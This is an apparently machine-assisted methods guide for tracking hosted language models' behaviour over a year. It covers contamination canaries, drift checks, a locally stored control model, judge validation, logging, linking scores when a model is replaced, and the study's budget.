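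*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends that benchmark builders hold some items back and add a canary string, a unique marker that anyone can later look for in a model's output as a sign that the benchmark was in its training data. The builders should put the marker in the published file but leave it out of the prompts, where it could affect the answers. The paper also cites a survey of 572 programming benchmarks, 82.5% of which did not address such contamination.

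A snapshot with fixed weights cannot learn the questions during the year. The fresh questions matter most when a new model replaces an old one, because the new model's training data may include questions from earlier waves. If the new model beats the old one by 12 points on the frozen questions but only 2 on the fresh ones, the frozen set has probably leaked into its training data. Forty questions are too few to show this reliably in one month, so the team compares the gap between frozen and fresh scores over several months before and after the switch.

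### When to run the battery

For the hourly check, the team uses whichever cheap detection method each endpoint allows. In their field trial of border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues put the average cost of hourly checks at $0.52 per endpoint per year, though most of those endpoints had low prices. If a model doesn't accept low temperatures or its reasoning is hidden, the team can instead send repeated short requests at the default settings.

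If the check raises an alarm, the team repeats it an hour later with a new sample. If the alarm recurs, the team runs the full battery on that model the same day. An extra run costs about $5, so the team doesn't need to wait several days to see whether the change lasts. The team leaves these extra runs out of the monthly series because they all come from unusual moments. It runs the monthly battery even without an alarm, since a one-word check can miss a new safety filter.

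The team compares every wave with the first one, because comparing each wave only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. LLM Weather Report's *About & Methodology* describes a public monitor that sends seven easy reasoning prompts to each model twice, six times a day. Three other models score the replies, and the monitor flags a fall of at least one point on a five-point scale since the previous run. A model that lost 0.3 points in each of four runs would fall by 1.2 points without triggering a flag.

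The time of day may matter too. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term trend in the 6,930 answers, but they attributed about 20% of the variance in average scores to daily and weekly rhythms. Together, these rhythms moved the score by up to 14 percentage points.

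Those rhythms may be partly or wholly due to chance. Tschisgale and Wulff found six significant peaks, and their spacing implies that about 87 frequencies were tested. If they allowed a 5% error rate at each frequency, chance would produce about four peaks. The team still guards against the rhythms, without extra effort, by spreading each question's five answers over five days and different hours and keeping the same timetable every month.

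### Judging the replies

The team uses a second open-weight model, also stored locally, to judge whether each reply corrects the mistake. They score each wave as it comes in, then rescore the whole year's replies at the end, in random order and without their dates.

Two people also label 100 replies after the first, sixth and last waves. Baltes and colleagues suggest aiming for a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8, where 1 means people always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict. If the two people's alpha is lower than 0.8, the team needs a clearer definition of a correction before it can attribute mistakes to the judge.

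### What the control shows

The measuring apparatus includes the script that sends the questions, the code that reads the replies, and the judge. A change in any of these can look like a change in a hosted model, but it should also affect the control, whose weights never change. The team therefore calculates

change in the service = (hosted model now − hosted model in wave 1) − (control now − control in wave 1)

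The table shows three possible results:

| Hosted model | Control | Difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% → 63% | 58% → 57% | −8 points | The service changed |
| 72% → 63% | 58% → 50% | −1 point | The apparatus changed |
| 72% → 72% | 58% → 66% | −8 points | The apparatus changed and hid a change in the service |

Before the first wave, the team runs the battery twice in one week as a null test and uses the results to set its threshold for a real change. Suppose it estimates a standard error of 1.6 points for a change in one hosted model. If the control is equally noisy, the difference between the model's change and the control's has a standard error of √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points. Three models and eleven later waves give 33 comparisons, so with a Bonferroni correction the difference has to exceed 3.17 standard errors, or 7.2 points, to count as real.

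The control costs little to run, so the team can ask it each question 20 times instead of five. This halves the control's standard error and lowers the threshold to 5.7 points.

The control has to be a stored copy, because companies that host open-weight models can change how those models run, as Chauvin and colleagues found. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) used request logs and continuous speed measurements from late 2025 to conclude that each hosted open-weight model is a service that depends on the provider and changes over time. Baltes and colleagues recommend an open model as a stable reference point, but they count cloud services among the ways to use one. A cloud service may be enough for a baseline that others can rerun, but a control needs weights and software that nobody else can change.

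The control can be a small model. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise researchers to start with small open models, largely because others can repeat the work (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*). The control also needs a score well away from 0% and 100%, so that a fault in the test setup can raise or lower it.

The control should stay on one machine, since Kaplan found that scores can vary between servers. At every wave, the team gives the control the same ten prompts at temperature zero, using software that makes its output repeatable. If any reply differs from the first wave's, the team knows that its own hardware or software has changed.

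Sometimes the team has to change its set-up, for instance because a provider drops an old API version. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of items whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or settings change. If the old and new set-ups both still work, the team can also run them in the same week.

### What the control misses

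The control reveals faults only in the parts of the setup that it shares with the hosted models. If a new version of a provider's programming library changes a default setting, the hosted model's answers may change while the control's stay the same. After subtracting the control's change, the team would wrongly attribute the remaining difference to the service. The team can catch this by saving the exact text of every request and comparing it with the requests from the first wave.

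The calculation also assumes that a fault moves both models' scores by the same amount. A judge that stopped counting gentle corrections would lower a tactful model's score more than a blunt model's. To test for this, the team can have the judge rescore the hosted model's saved replies from the first wave. Any difference beyond the judge's usual noise must come from the judging.

Even when the service has clearly changed, the cause could be anything from new weights to a different routing rule. A higher correction rate may only mean that the model has become better at recognising tests, and the scores don't measure how it handles subjects outside the battery.

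### What to save

Baltes and colleagues liken saved model replies to interview transcripts, because the same question may get a different answer two months later. They cite a check of 18 software engineering papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the studies had enough material to be rerun, and none of their original results could be fully reproduced.

Their guidelines require researchers to report the exact model version, the date and the settings they chose. They also recommend reporting default settings, since these can change, and publishing full logs where privacy allows. For every request, the team saves:

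- the date and time, the model identifier it requested and the one the API returned
- the host, the API version and the version of the programming library
- every setting, including defaults and the reasoning effort
- its own system prompt and the full question
- the complete raw reply or error message, the reason the reply ended and the number of tokens
- any fingerprint of the provider's set-up that the API returns

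A fingerprint can reveal that something changed, but researchers cannot use it to restore the earlier set-up. The judge's labels go in a separate file so that rescoring never alters the raw replies. Epoch AI, a research group that runs a public benchmarking database, stores the prompt, reply and score for each question. Internally, it also links each evaluation to the exact version of the code that ran it.

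A study of models that use tools also needs a runtime trace, which lists each tool the model used, what it sent and what came back. Baltes and colleagues distinguish this trace from the interaction log, which contains the prompts and replies. Without the trace, nobody could tell whether a model with web search had changed or had found different pages.

### Replacing a retired model

In month 7, the company behind model B releases a successor, B2. The team adds B2 to that month's wave without waiting for a retirement notice, because the notice may leave no time for another wave. It runs both models on the same frozen questions:

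| Subject | B | B2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 80% | 82% | +2 |
| Law | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| History | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Personal finance | 60% | 76% | +16 |
| All frozen questions | 70% | 78% | +8 |

The company retires B in month 9. From then on, the team subtracts 8 points from B2's overall score to continue B's series. If B2 scores 75% in month 10, its linked score is 67%. That is three points below B's score in month 7, which matches B2's own drop since that month.

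The 8-point adjustment works only for this mix of subjects. Suppose B2's score on personal finance falls from 76% to 72%. Subtracting 8 gives 64%, which is higher than B's 60%, so a chart of the finance questions would show a rise of four points when B2 had fallen by four. Subtracting the 16-point difference for finance gives 56%, which shows the fall correctly.

Separate adjustments help only with differences the team thought to look for. They are also less precise, because each subject has only 40 frozen questions. The right adjustment can depend on a single word. In Parikh's first panel, "right?" swayed newer models less than older ones, but "maybe?" raised agreement in all of them, so an adjustment based on one kind of question would be misleading for the other.

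Education researchers use a similar method when a test changes. In 2017, NAEP moved its reading test for younger pupils to tablets but gave a random group the 2015 paper version. It used the paper results to link 2017 to 2015, and the random assignment to link the tablet results to the paper ones.

In educational testing, too, a single adjustment can be wrong for part of a test. When NAEP moved its mathematics test for 17- and 18-year-olds to tablets in 2019, average scores on the same questions were 2.6 percentage points lower than on paper. The gap was 1.4 points in algebra but 3.7 in data analysis. Researchers therefore check subgroups before they accept a link between two versions of a test. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes a 2004 check in which 9-year-old boys scored 4 points lower on a new reading test than on the old one, while girls' scores showed no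 measurable difference.

NAEP's random groups were equally able on average, so a gap between them could come only from the test or from chance. But B and B2 are different models, and the 8-point difference between them is mostly a real change in what users get. Subtracting the 8 points removes that change from the chart. The team therefore publishes the raw scores with a visible break in month 7, and uses the linked series only to look for changes during each model's time in the study.

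Linking also adds error. The change from month 1 to month 10 combines B's change from month 1 to month 7 with B2's change from month 7 to month 10, so its standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.3 points before the team subtracts the control. A second replacement would raise it to 2.8.

The fresh questions need a link as well, because one month's set may be harder than another's. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that two tests can be linked through shared questions or shared test-takers. Models work well as shared test-takers because they don't get tired or improve with practice. The control answers every fresh set, so an unusually low score from it is a rough sign that the set is hard.

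### What the study costs

The three hosted models produce 200 × 5 × 12 × 3 = 36,000 answers. At 500 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, the output costs $180. The other figures in this budget are assumptions:

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models' answers | 18 million tokens | $180 |
| Hourly checks | Three endpoints for a year | $7 |
| Extra runs of the battery | 20 runs for alarms, the null test and the overlap with B2 | $100 |
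| Computer for the control and judge | One workstation | $4,000 |
| Staff | 476 hours at $50 | $23,800 |
| Total | | About $28,100 |

The plan allows 160 staff hours for writing questions, 80 for building the software, 96 for running the waves, 20 for labelling replies and 120 for analysis. The judge runs on the team's own machine, so there is no fee per reply. At one reply per second, it would take about 23 hours to score the year's 84,000 replies, including 48,000 from the control.

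The hosted models' answers account for less than 1% of the total cost. Reasoning would raise their cost, since providers usually bill it as output. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per answer, the $180 would rise to $900, which is still a small share.

Collecting ten answers per question instead of five would cost another $180. Doubling the number of questions would add the same output cost plus about $8,000 in staff time, but new questions usually improve the precision of general claims more than repeated answers do.

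Testing models as agents is far more expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models once through nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000. At that average price per model, testing three models every month for a year would cost $160,000, and running each test eight times would raise the cost to $1.28 million. The article recommends sharing full logs in a common format so that other groups don't pay to repeat the same runs.

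For a study of short answers, the harder problem is keeping people available to maintain it. Only volunteers have maintained HELM, a well-known set of language model tests from Stanford, since 1 June 2026. Its *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on HELM's leaderboards and warns that tests may break as companies change their APIs and retire models.

This plan allows eight staff hours per wave for such problems. If the only person who understands the software leaves in month 6, the team might not add B2 before B disappears, and it could not recover the missing comparison later, even by paying the provider.
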